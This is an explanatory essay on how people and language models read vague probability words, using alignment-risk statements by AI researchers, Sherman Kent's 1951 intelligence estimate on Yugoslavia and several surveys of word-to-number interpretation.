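# Vague probability words in the debate over whether AI alignment is achievable

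## The problem and where it was first noticed

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can do this for systems far more capable than people, and about how bad the results would be if nobody can. They mostly state their odds in words, calling success "possible" or "plausible" and disaster "unlikely" or "a real risk". Different readers take the same word to mean very different probabilities.

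In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the accompanying definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and a person who wanted to stop them would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. That would be a failure of alignment on the largest scale. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), written for Forbes Australia, reported the same warning without giving a probability, so its readers learn what might happen and by when, but not how likely it is. For an event this bad, "high" might mean 5%, since few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing, but it might also mean 90%.

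Christiano told the Toronto audience that it was hard to say what a high risk was, but that if development went on as fast as possible, a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip". He hoped the true figure was lower, because he hoped governments would step in. A week after the first lecture, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview in which Christiano spoke of "a pretty severe risk" over the next six to twelve months. When Patel asked where he would place that risk, Christiano said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

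In Toronto, Christiano had described the risk over the same six to twelve months as "meaningful" and "material". "Pretty severe" sounds much worse than either, though "severe" may describe the harm as well as the odds. All three phrases probably stood for much the same belief.

The figures don't quite settle what "high risk" meant, either. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) sets the two statements side by side, but one covers three years and the other covers one. If the risk stayed at 10% a year, the total over three years would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Christiano thinks much of the risk lies beyond the first year, so his three-year figure is presumably higher than 27% but lower than the coin flip he gave for development at full speed. A reader who collected all these remarks could place "high risk" at roughly a quarter to a half, but few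 will collect them.

The number Patel drew out is a credence: the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a person gives to a claim. It describes a state of belief. Nobody can get it by counting past cases, since there are no past AI takeovers to count. "High risk" is a probability word, meaning any word or phrase that conveys how likely something is without a number. (Researchers who study such words say "verbal probability expression".)

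Optimists use vague probability words too. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, holds that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) gives several reasons for optimism but no odds, so a reader could put Leike's confidence at 60% or at 95%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees "a strong chance" that very powerful AI could arrive very soon and "a decent chance" that the world will eventually need much more significant action against its risks. But *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) also cautions that nothing in it is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", which makes it hard to know how to interpret either phrase.

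Yet Amodei had given a number four months earlier. Asked at a public event for his "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe, he said he hated the term and then answered 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, gave both a vague word and a number unprompted in September 2026. He wrote that AI "could kill all humans", which is consistent with any probability above zero, and then that he personally put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

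### "A serious possibility"

American intelligence officers ran into the problem of vague probability words in the spring of 1951. Yugoslavia, a communist state, had broken with the Soviet bloc three years earlier, and American officials feared that the Soviet Union would use force to bring it back. The Office of National Estimates, a new body inside the CIA, had to judge the danger. It wrote National Intelligence Estimates, which gave the President and senior officials the joint view of the intelligence agencies. Sherman Kent, a historian from Yale, helped run the office.

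The Office's twenty-ninth estimate, NIE-29, appeared on 20 March 1951. A CIA briefing paper from that spring, CIA's *Yugoslavia*, reproduces its conclusion. The analysts could not tell whether the Kremlin had decided to attack. They described three ways it might be reasoning: that an attack could succeed without serious Western intervention, that Western support for Yugoslavia would make it too costly and too likely to start a general war, or that a general war was acceptable anyway. Then came the judgement. Military and propaganda preparations in the neighbouring Soviet satellite states showed that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility". (Most retellings speak of a Soviet attack. The estimate expected satellite armies to do the fighting, with "unofficial" Soviet help.)

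The phrase "serious possibility" went through several stages of review, and everyone involved had a chance to object to it. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964), an essay for the CIA's internal journal, describes the process. The Office prepared a draft from the agencies' written contributions, and about twenty specialists on the Soviet Union, its satellites and Yugoslavia worked hard on it. The Board of National Estimates, the senior panel to which Kent belonged, presided over the near-final version. A committee of agency representatives, chaired by the Director of Central Intelligence, then revised and approved it.

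A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, probably the estimate's most important group of readers, asked Kent what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent said he personally put them at around 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean odds "very considerably lower". Kent then asked the other members of the Board what odds they had had in mind when they agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

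The estimate had misled its readers, and it had also let the people who wrote it believe they agreed when they did not. Kent writes that he and Max Foster, a lawyer and colleague on the Board, were shaken above all that members who had worked over the estimate "had failed to communicate with each other". The Office had by then published estimates for five months, and Kent wondered whether the Board had been "seeming to agree" all that time without really agreeing.

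The Board members' answers to Kent mix differences of opinion about Yugoslavia with differences about what "serious possibility" means, and Kent's account gives no way to separate them. A member who answered 20% may have thought an attack improbable and considered "serious possibility" a fair phrase for that chance, or he may have read the evidence as Kent did and differed only in the number he put on it. The answers are also not a controlled measurement, since Kent was recalling informal conversations with a small Board more than thirteen years later. Still, a group of experts with strong reasons to be careful signed the same sentence while holding credences that ranged from 20% to 80%. This is a hidden disagreement, in which people hold different credences but their shared words make them seem to agree.

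Popular versions make the story neater than Kent's own account. In a widely read 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article, Andrew Mauboussin and Michael Mauboussin write that Kent puzzled over what "serious possibility" meant and interpreted it as 65%. An online textbook chapter with the same title as Kent's essay quotes their version at length. In Kent's account, he had helped approve the phrase, and he gives no sign of having doubted its meaning until a reader asked. The difference matters because a writer who already knows what he means will find it hard to notice that his words don't convey it. The Mauboussins also write that Kent concluded the solution was to use numbers. In fact, he and Foster drew up a table that matched a handful of standard phrases to ranges of odds, and Kent went on arguing for carefully chosen words.

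The Office kept using the phrase "serious possibility" after the problem was discovered. CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), issued on 4 May, six weeks after the original estimate, reported heavy Soviet equipment still arriving in Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania, at least one Bulgarian tank division and four infantry divisions along the Yugoslav border, and signs of stockpiling. The analysts wrote that these developments did not warrant the conclusion that an attack would take place, but gave "added emphasis" to the earlier finding that it was a serious possibility. That wording fits several readings. A reader who had taken the first estimate to mean 25% might now think 35%, one who had taken it to mean 65% might think 75%, and a third might decide that the odds had not changed and the analysts had merely become surer of them.

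No attack came in 1951 or later. That doesn't show who on the Board was right, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five.

### From a belief to a decision

The Yugoslav case follows a three-step pattern that recurs wherever people put odds into words, and meaning can be lost at each step. Someone holds a belief with a certain strength and picks a word for it. A reader turns the word back into a number, or at least a rough sense of how worried to be, which then goes into an argument or a decision.

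Speakers lose precision when they choose a word to express a probability. Kent gives the example of an officer describing an airfield photographed from the air. All the aircraft on it are military and many stand in fortified bays, so the evidence makes the case for a military airfield "say, 90 percent of the way", and the officer reports that it is "almost certainly" one. That phrase conveys the estimate tolerably well. Kent thought that on harder questions writers often use a phrase that seems to have a definite meaning but relieves them of responsibility for it, and he counted "serious possibility" among these phrases. People can also have more respectable motives for being vague. Christiano found it hard to say what a high risk was, and someone with only a rough sense of the odds may feel that a vague word is the honest choice.

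Someone who reads a probability word has to guess the belief behind it. When the Mauboussins asked 1,700 people what "real possibility" meant, the middle 90% of answers ran from 20% to 80%, as wide as the spread on Kent's Board. Readers seldom find out that they have guessed wrong, because a wrong guess feels the same as understanding. The Policy Planning chairman and Patel found out by asking, but someone reading an estimate or a news report of a lecture has nobody to ask.

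Whether the error does harm depends on the decision. Yugoslavia had formally asked the United States for arms, and that spring American, British and French officials were discussing industrial aid in London and military supplies in Washington. Suppose the choice was between rushing weapons out of American stocks, during a war in Korea, and supplying them slowly. As invented figures, suppose that rushing does 10 units of harm whatever happens, that an attack on a poorly armed Yugoslavia would do 20 units of extra harm, and that the weapons would prevent all of that extra harm. The expected harm from waiting is the probability of attack times 20. At 20% that is 4 units, less than the harm from rushing, so the official should wait. At 80% it is 16 units, so he should rush. Two officials with the same values and the same estimate could therefore make opposite choices because they read two words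 in it differently, and each choice would be correct given that official's reading.

The precaution sacrifices 10 units to prevent a loss of 20, so it is worth taking only if the probability of that loss is above 10/20, or 50%. A vague word is dangerous when this threshold falls within the range of probabilities people take the word to mean. If the loss were 200 units, the threshold would drop to 5%, and even the member of Kent's Board with the lowest estimate would send the weapons.

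The same arithmetic applies to AI, and how much the vagueness of "high risk" matters depends on how harmful someone thinks a delay would be. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks would take at least some months and possibly six to twelve. To someone who weighs that delay against human extinction, the threshold is tiny, and it hardly matters whether "high risk" means 10% or 50%. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* applies similar reasoning to his new estimate, arguing that even 5% is far from small given the stakes. But a senator who fears that any slowdown hands China the lead will consider the delay much more harmful. That senator's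 threshold could easily be 20% or 30%, well within what a reasonable person might take "high risk" to mean.

Kent's discovery raises three questions for the alignment debate. The first is how much the number a speaker means differs from the number a reader understands, when both are measured properly. The second is how often those gaps hide a real disagreement over whether alignment is achievable, and how often they cause arguments between people who hold nearly the same credence. The third is whether the remedies that intelligence agencies and climate scientists have tried, such as plain numbers or official lists of words with fixed ranges, would work on a subject where the experts themselves are unsure what their number is.

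## What numbers people attach to probability words

Kent's Board was small, and its members may have disagreed about Yugoslavia as much as about the phrase. To find out what a phrase means on its own, a researcher leaves out the event and asks many people what number the words suggest. In 1964, the year of Kent's essay, David Wark did this in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveying 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon.

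Wark's questionnaire listed 41 expressions and offered 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% for each. Respondents could also reply that no number fitted. He treated an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one, and 16 of the 41 passed. Among analysts, the most common answer for "probably" was 75%, and 90% of them answered within 10 points of that. "Likely" (most often 70%) and "unlikely" (most often 20%) also passed. "Possibly" failed because barely half the analysts answered within 10 points of its most common value, 50%. Their answers ranged from about 10% to 80%.

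Analysts also disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant, thirteen years after the Yugoslavia estimate. Their most common answer was 60%, but only 49% of them gave a number close to that, and answers ranged from about 25% to 95%. Wark noticed that policy officers tended to give lower numbers than analysts, which would fit the State Department chairman's surprise in 1951. But for "serious possibility", the policy officers' most common answer was 70%, higher than the analysts'.

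Wark's test of agreement is loose, because two colleagues who put "likely" at 60% and 80% both count as agreeing. He also suspected that many people who disliked putting numbers on words had not returned the form, so his sample probably leans towards those who found the exercise sensible.

### Three ways to measure a meaning

Wark asked for a single best number, as most later researchers have. This question is quick to answer, but one number doesn't show how wide a range a vague word covers. Kent took "possible" to cover everything from 10% to 90%. Wark recorded any range as its midpoint, so Kent's answer would have become 50%, the same as that of someone who thought "possible" meant an even chance.

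Asking for a minimum and a maximum would preserve Kent's answer, but a range cuts off sharply at both ends and treats every number inside it as an equally good fit. Few people think "likely" fits 51% as well as it fits 74%.

A membership function avoids both problems. It is a curve that scores every probability from 0 (the word doesn't apply) to 1 (the probability is a perfect example of the word). To draw the curve, researchers show someone a series of known probabilities, for instance as spinners with coloured sectors of different sizes, and ask how well the word describes each.

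An imaginary reader, Ann, thinks "likely" doesn't fit a probability of 50% or below, fits 75% perfectly, and no longer fits at 95%, where she would say "almost certain". Suppose she scores the fit from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), and her score rises and falls in straight lines. For a probability of p percent, the score is then (p − 50)/25 between 50 and 75, and (95 − p)/20 between 75 and 95. A 60% chance scores 0.4, a 70% chance 0.8 and an 85% chance 0.5. If someone asks Ann for a single number, she gives the peak, 75%. If they ask for a range, she says 50–95%, or a narrower range that leaves out the numbers that barely fit.

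Suppose Bob's curve for "likely" starts at 40%, peaks at 60% and ends at 80%. The two curves cross at about 67%, where both have a value of roughly 0.67. A speaker who wants both Ann and Bob to accept the word should therefore use it only for chances near two in three.

Membership functions can also separate two kinds of scatter that look the same in single numbers. If a thousand people give different numbers for a word, they may share one broad curve and each pick a somewhat arbitrary point on it, or they may have narrow curves in different places and so mean different things by the word. Drawing a curve takes many questions for each person and word, so the largest surveys collect single numbers, and researchers have to look for indirect signs of which kind of scatter they have found.

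### How well the averages agree

The average probability people attach to a phrase is fairly similar from one group to the next. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people about 41 phrases and got reasonably consistent answers. They also found that opposite phrases were not symmetric around 50%. "Quite likely" averaged 79%, while "quite unlikely" averaged 11% rather than the 21% that symmetry would predict.

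In 1990 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 expressions. The respondents included students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers, and for most expressions the averages varied only modestly between these groups. Mosteller and Youtz also found a rule of thumb that accounts for the lopsidedness. Adding "very" to a word halves its distance from the nearer end of the scale, and a negated word lies half as far from 0 as the original lies from 100. "Quite likely" is 21 points below 100, so the rule gives 10.5% for "quite unlikely", almost exactly the figure Lichtenstein and Newman had found.

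The main exception was "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that some people put it near zero and others near 50%. The overall average, about 37%, represents neither group. The two clusters suggest that people understood the word differently, since the answers of people who shared one broad meaning would be more likely to scatter around a single peak.

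*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 studies from 1967 to 2018, each with between 11 and 683 participants, and calculated averages for 35 phrases. The averages are spread fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". For 29 of the phrases, however, the studies' averages differed by more than chance would explain. The participants included students, nurses, auditors and cancer patients in several countries, and some answered with a medical or financial setting in mind, so the pooled averages are only rough guides.

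People agree more on how to rank probability words than on what numbers to attach to them. Vogel and colleagues cite a comparison in which British, Greek and Malaysian respondents ranked 23 phrases in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers.

The numbers people typically attach to these words have hardly changed in sixty years, at least among English speakers. Wark's analysts most often gave 70% for "likely", 60% for "better than even" and 20% for "unlikely". In 2019 Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider of the University of Illinois published *Perception of Probability Words*, an internet survey of mostly undergraduates. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists the survey's median answers, which were again 70%, 60% and 20%.

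### CAPphrase

The largest open dataset on probability words that the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski could find covered just over a hundred people, so he built an online quiz, which more than 5,000 people took. He published the results in *CAPphrase* in 2026. Participants first saw ten pairs of phrases and chose the phrase in each pair that conveyed the higher probability. The last pair repeated the first in reverse order to test consistency. Participants then typed a number from 0 to 100 for each of 19 phrases, which appeared in random order and without any event attached.

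Thimons (2026) tabulated the answers of all 5,174 participants in *Tidy Tuesday*. The phrases below are the closest to the language of the alignment debate. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the average, and the last column leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of answers.

| Phrase | Mean (%) | Median (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Middle 80% of answers (%) |
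|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 94.0 | 95 | 5.8 | 90–99 |
| Highly likely | 85.3 | 90 | 10.9 | 75–95 |
| Likely | 72.6 | 75 | 10.3 | 60–85 |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0 | 60 | 20.5 | 25–80 |
| May happen | 41.9 | 40 | 17.0 | 20–60 |
| Might happen | 40.0 | 40 | 17.7 | 15–60 |
| Could happen | 39.7 | 40 | 18.2 | 15–60 |
| Unlikely | 19.0 | 20 | 11.3 | 5–30 |
| Highly unlikely | 9.2 | 5 | 12.4 | 1–20 |
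| Remote chance | 8.7 | 5 | 9.9 | 1–20 |

Of the 19 phrases, "realistic possibility" drew the most varied estimates, with twice the standard deviation of "likely". The Mauboussins found a similar spread for "real possibility". British intelligence analysts officially use "realistic possibility" to mean a 40–50% chance, as Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, but the median participant put it above that range.

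People seem to take "realistic possibility" in two ways. In *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 reanalysed the quiz without human steering and found that most people read the phrase as about 60%, while a sizeable minority put it below 30%. The minority may hear it as a caveat, as in "only a possibility". This looks like a milder version of the split over "possible".

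"Could", "might" and "may" all had a median of 40%. Evan Hubinger's warning that AI "could kill all humans" came with a probability of more than 10%. If he meant only slightly more than 10%, about nine in ten of Kucharski's participants would have given "could happen" on its own a higher number than his. Many would presumably give it a lower number in a sentence about human extinction, since the event described changes how people interpret the word.

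Mosteller and Youtz's rule still works here. Under that rule, adding "highly" should halve a word's distance from 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. "Likely" averages 73%, so "highly likely" should average about 86%, and it averages 85%. "Unlikely" averages 19%, so "highly unlikely" should average 9.5%, and it averages 9.2%.

Some of the spread at the low end is probably accidental, because a few people seem to have misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". Kucharski therefore drops answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's mean, while Thimons keeps them. Rounding also limits the precision of the results. More than half the answers were multiples of 10, almost a third ended in 5, and one in five participants rounded every answer.

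The participants were self-selected and don't represent the public. More than three-quarters were native English speakers, most of those who named a country lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and highly educated people were over-represented. This is less of a drawback here than usual, because readers of arguments about AI alignment probably have a similar demographic makeup. Nationality and age explained little of the variation in the answers. Americans gave numbers about 1.03 times as high as Britons, and people aged 55 to 64 gave numbers about 0.97 times as high as those aged 35 to 44.

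### Whether people agree with themselves

*How likely is 'likely'?* used the pairs to check the numbers in a different way, with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from their match results. The model gives each phrase a strength, and the probability that people choose phrase A over phrase B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two strengths. People choose each phrase half the time if the strengths are equal, and choose A 88% of the time if a exceeds b by 2.

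The model does not use the numbers that participants typed, yet it ranked the phrases in almost the same order as their median numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.995 (1 would be a perfect match). This is strong evidence of a shared ordering, but the order is firm only between phrases that are far apart. "Could happen" ranks above "unlikely" with a probability of 88%. "Likely" ranked above "probable" in only 53% of 473 direct comparisons, and "could happen" and "might happen" split almost evenly. A writer who moves from "might" to "could" will not convey that a risk is rising.

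People also often contradicted themselves. When a person's numbers for two phrases were within 5 points of each other, their choice of the stronger phrase matched those numbers only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the numbers were more than 40 points apart, the choice matched 99% of the time. For example, someone might pick "probable" as stronger than "likely", then a few minutes later give 75% for "likely" and 72% for "probable". So part of the variation in the survey comes from each person's own vague sense of the words.

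Research reviewed by Vogel and colleagues suggests that each person uses probability words fairly consistently, but that usage can differ considerably from one person to another. Someone who follows one researcher closely for years can therefore learn what that researcher means by "likely". Most readers of a public debate don't get that chance, because they hear from dozens of speakers.

### Two readers of the same word

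In a survey this large, the average is very precise even when individual answers differ widely. For "realistic possibility", the standard deviation of 20.5 points divided by the square root of 5,174 gives a standard error of about 0.3 points, so sampling error leaves the average uncertain by little more than half a point either way. If answers follow a bell curve, the expected gap between two randomly chosen respondents is about 1.13 times the standard deviation, or 12 points for "likely", 21 for "could happen" and 23 for "realistic possibility". The real answers are lumpier than a bell curve, but these estimates should be about right.

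These gaps matter more in an argument than the averages do, because an argument takes place between individuals. If a writer chooses "could happen" because its average reading matches the probability they have in mind, the typical reader will still take it to mean a probability far from that one.

People also seem to use probability words differently as speakers and as readers. In *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022) gave 250 people a grid of 100 tiles and a phrase describing their chance of drawing an orange tile and winning a prize, and asked them to colour in the number of tiles that matched the phrase. In another task, the same people chose phrases to describe grids that were already coloured. They coloured very few tiles for "almost no chance", yet also chose that phrase for grids with more orange than they had typically coloured themselves.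 In general, people interpreted a phrase as a more extreme number than the numbers they used it to describe. If that holds outside the experiment, even a listener who uses words exactly as the speaker does will tend to interpret a strong phrase as stronger than the speaker meant.

People underestimate how much others' readings of probability words differ from their own. In 1988 the Norwegian psychologists Wibecke Brun and Karl Halvor Teigen asked doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would contain 90% of other doctors' readings. On average the ranges contained less than 65% of them. In a 1994 study of 23 phrases, auditors' 90% ranges contained only 56% of their colleagues' answers. Both groups use such phrases at work, where a misreading can have serious consequences.

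### "Plausible" and other phrases from the debate

"Plausible" is one of the most common words in arguments about AI risk, but almost nobody has measured what probability people attach to it. It is not among Wark's 41 expressions, Kucharski's 19, or the 35 that Vogel and colleagues analysed. It is also missing from the table of 115 phrases, compiled from earlier studies, in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

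Rakotondravony and colleagues included "plausible" in their tile experiment, with 50 native speakers of each of five languages. They published the English average only as a point on a chart, but they note that it was close to what French speakers drew for "plus d'une chance sur deux", meaning a better than even chance. That suggests English speakers read "plausible" as somewhat above 50%. The evidence is thin because it comes from 50 people and concerns a prize draw, while people normally use "plausible" for explanations and scenarios. The paper is also inconsistent about whether French speakers read the French word "plausible" differently. The results for "implausible" are even harder to interpret, because English speakers hardly ever chose it to describe a grid and the middle half of the answers for its Mandarin translation covered 91 points.

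Something can be possible without being plausible, so people should on average attach a higher number to "plausible" than to "possible". Duan and colleagues put "possible" at 46% after pooling their sources, and Mosteller and Youtz put it at 37%. Answers for "plausible" probably vary widely because, like "realistic possibility", the word marks an outcome as worth taking seriously without indicating how probable it is. Until somebody runs the survey, a guess consistent with this is an average of 50–60%, with the middle 80% of answers running from roughly 20% to 80%.

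Duan and colleagues' table has entries for several phrases that turn up in warnings about AI and that other surveys leave out:

- "High chance": 81%
- "Meaningful chance": 72%
- "Non-negligible chance": 60%
- "Low chance": 28%
- "Very low chance": 14%

Each figure comes from only 27 people, and people may interpret "chance" differently from "risk", which implies a bad outcome. Still, some of the figures are far from what AI researchers seem to mean. Christiano, for instance, used "meaningful" for a takeover risk of roughly 10%. A small group of readers took "very low chance" to mean about one in seven, so anyone who calls a risk "very low" to mean one in a thousand has reason to worry about being misread.

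### How language models read the same words

Many people now put uncertain questions to language models, which mostly answer in words rather than numbers. In August 2026 Petridis and colleagues reported the numbers that 19 models assign to 11 probability words. They asked each model about each word ten times and compared the results with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly at 0, 50 and 100 percent.

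The largest gap between models and people was again at "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The human average falls between two clusters of answers, and the models' average is close to one of them. Several of the strongest models became less consistent on this word when asked to explain their number. The researchers suspect that explaining leads models to draw on both human readings of the word, though ten answers per model are too few to test this.

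For most other words, the models gave somewhat higher numbers than people did. If a model also uses the words this way when it writes, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will think the risk is smaller than the model estimated. The gap seemed about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

The human benchmark is also more than 35 years old, so part of the gap may come from a change in how people use these words. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 in Mosteller and Youtz's figures, 92 among Kucharski's participants, and about 96 in the models' answers. The sum for "probable" and "improbable" barely differs, at about 84 in the old figures and 85 in the new.

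Petridis and colleagues then tested whether models interpret probability phrases the same way they use them. They gave a model a number and asked for a fitting phrase, then showed it the phrase in a separate conversation and asked for the number. GPT-5.5 was the most consistent model, with an average error of 4.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error of 6.6. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 on average, and four of the smaller models did worse than that.

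The size of the reported gap between chatbots and people depends on which people and which models researchers compare. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's readings differed from those of Fagen-Ulmschneider's 123 respondents on 12 of 17 phrases, including a 15-point difference on "likely". USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) put "likely" at 80% for chatbots and 65% for humans. The median in Kucharski's much larger survey was 75%, which would reduce the gap to 5 points.

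How a model interprets a probability word is also a poor guide to how it uses one. Duan and colleagues had models answer exam questions using phrases that express uncertainty, then calculated which number for each phrase best predicted whether the answer was right. For GPT-4o on science questions, "I think" came out at 71%, "very likely" at 36% and "likely" at zero. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical questions, "likely" came out at nearly 100%. A reader could not have guessed from the word "likely" how often either model was right, though this method can give extreme values for phrases a model seldom used, and both models are now old.

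## How subject, stakes and prior belief change the number

Kucharski's participants saw each phrase on its own, but in an argument a probability word always applies to an event, and the event changes the number readers assign to the word. The same reader can take "a chance" to mean about 40% for one event and less than 20% for another.

Readers mostly agree less on what a probability word means when it appears in a full sentence than when it stands alone. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, describe two studies, one of political forecasters and one of students, in which people's numbers for most expressions varied more within a specific context than without one. This is probably because people also interpret the context differently. Kucharski's table therefore probably understates how much readers differ over real sentences about AI.

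The experiments below concerned sprained ankles, migraines, oil prices and the climate, so any conclusion drawn from them about statements on alignment is a prediction.

### Common and rare events

An event's base rate is how often events of that kind happen. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, studied how it affects the way professional weather forecasters interpret such expressions. The US National Weather Service told these forecasters to use "chance" only for a 30–50% probability of rain, so the word had a fixed meaning for them.

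The researchers gave the forecasters medical sentences instead. According to Wallsten and Budescu, the forecasters put the "chance" that an ankle twisted in a football match was sprained rather than broken at 39% on average. They put the "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu vaccination at 18%, well outside the range they used at work. Sprains are common, while life-threatening reactions to the vaccine are rare.

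In a second experiment, students read forecasts that differed only in the event's prior probability, as judged by a separate group. Their interpretations of the probability word looked like some kind of average of its usual meaning and the base rate. A reader who normally takes "likely" to mean 75% and gives the two equal weight would read it as about 83% for something that happens nine times in ten, and about 43% for something that happens one time in ten.

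A vague word leaves a wide range of probabilities open, so a reader can reasonably use what they know about the event to choose a number within that range. But if the event is rare, the speaker has presumably already allowed for that, and the reader may be counting the rarity twice.

The base rate strongly affected how people interpreted middling and high words, such as "possible" and "usually", but had much less effect on low words such as "rarely". AI takeover has no base rate, and people disagree about which past events resemble it. Someone who thinks of earlier technologies that people learned to control will start from a low figure, while someone who thinks of species that died out when more capable ones arrived will start from a high one. Going by the experiments, these two readers should differ widely in the probability they take "a takeover is possible" to mean, and less for "a takeover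 is unlikely".

Readers who have no statistics to go on may interpret a probability word by the number of outcomes they can imagine. Wallsten and Budescu report that how well people thought a given probability fit a low or middling phrase depended on whether the event was one of two alternatives or one of four. So a reader who pictures only two futures, one with aligned AI and one without, may interpret a forecast differently from a reader who pictures several.

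Readers may also judge whether an outcome is "likely" by how typical it seems. Karl Halvor Teigen describes an example in a lecture looking back on this research, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (Teigen, 2025). Participants saw a probability distribution for the cost of a highway project. A cost of 100–110 million dollars had a probability of 16%, yet 79% of participants called it "likely", apparently because it was in the middle of the distribution. The highest costs on the chart also had a combined probability of 16%, but few participants called them likely. If people treat AI forecasts the same way, they will call an unremarkable future "likely" and an equally probable catastrophe "not likely".

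Numbers reduce this problem but don't remove it. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, Windschitl and Weber (1999) showed people experts' numerical forecasts and asked them to rate how certain the events felt on scales without numbers. The ratings still changed with the context, and how typical an event was could affect them independently of its base rate.

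### Severity

Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, gave people medical scenarios and found that on average they read the same word as a higher probability when the condition was more serious. The result is hard to interpret because serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, and rarity should lower the number while severity raises it. Both seemed to matter, but context also had strong effects that neither could explain. In the forecasters' answers about flu vaccination, rarity seems to have had the larger effect, since the deadly outcome got the lower number.

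Other early studies found otherwise. Wallsten and Budescu cite one in which cancer patients responded similarly to descriptions of death and of illness as side effects of a blood transfusion. In another they cite, people gave 24 French expressions higher numbers on average in predictions that a child would pass a test than in predictions that the child would fail, which looks more like optimism than worry.

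In 2011 the psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner studied the same question using environmental risks. They varied how bad an outcome was but kept its base rate the same, and people again gave higher numbers for the worse outcomes. This is better evidence than the medical scenarios because rarity can't explain the difference.

Weber and Hilton's explanation was a "worry effect", in which a frightening event draws attention to the higher probabilities that a word allows. Readers may instead be acting prudently. Underestimating a serious danger usually does more harm than overestimating it, so a reader who is unsure what "possible" means has a reason to lean towards the higher figure. A third explanation is that readers suspect the speaker of softening bad news.

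Worry and prudence should both raise the probability people assign to "a real chance of human extinction" relative to "a real chance of a recession". But extinction also seems far rarer than a recession, which should lower it. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

In 2003 Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag found that speakers choose stronger probability words for the more severe of two equally likely events. A reader who doesn't allow for this will overestimate the probability that an AI researcher has in mind when describing a severe outcome.

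### Politeness and blame

People often use probability words to be tactful. Someone told that it will "possibly" snow tomorrow takes the word as a sign of uncertainty, but someone told that their bad breath is "possibly" why people avoid them will assume the speaker is fairly sure. *Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) uses these examples and cites a study of American English speakers in which 39% of probability terms served to protect someone's feelings or pride rather than to convey likelihood.

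A study of 810 people in France tested whether tact could explain why people read the same probability word as a higher number when the outcome is more severe. Participants imagined a family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, or saying the same about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. For each condition, participants rated how well every probability from 10% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points, matched what the doctor thought. The best-matching probability averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness.

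The researchers then asked why the doctor had put it that way. For deafness, 60% of participants thought the doctor was being tactful rather than unsure, compared with 17% for insomnia. The perceived motive made a large difference to the number:

| What the participant thought the doctor was doing | Insomnia: average peak (%) | Deafness: average peak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | 57 | 55 |
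| Being tactful | 71 | 74 |
| All participants | 59 | 67 |

The illness hardly affected the number when participants attributed the same motive to the doctor. If only 17% of participants had thought the doctor was being tactful in the sentence about deafness, its average would have been about 58%, and the severity effect would have vanished. It did vanish among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure both times.

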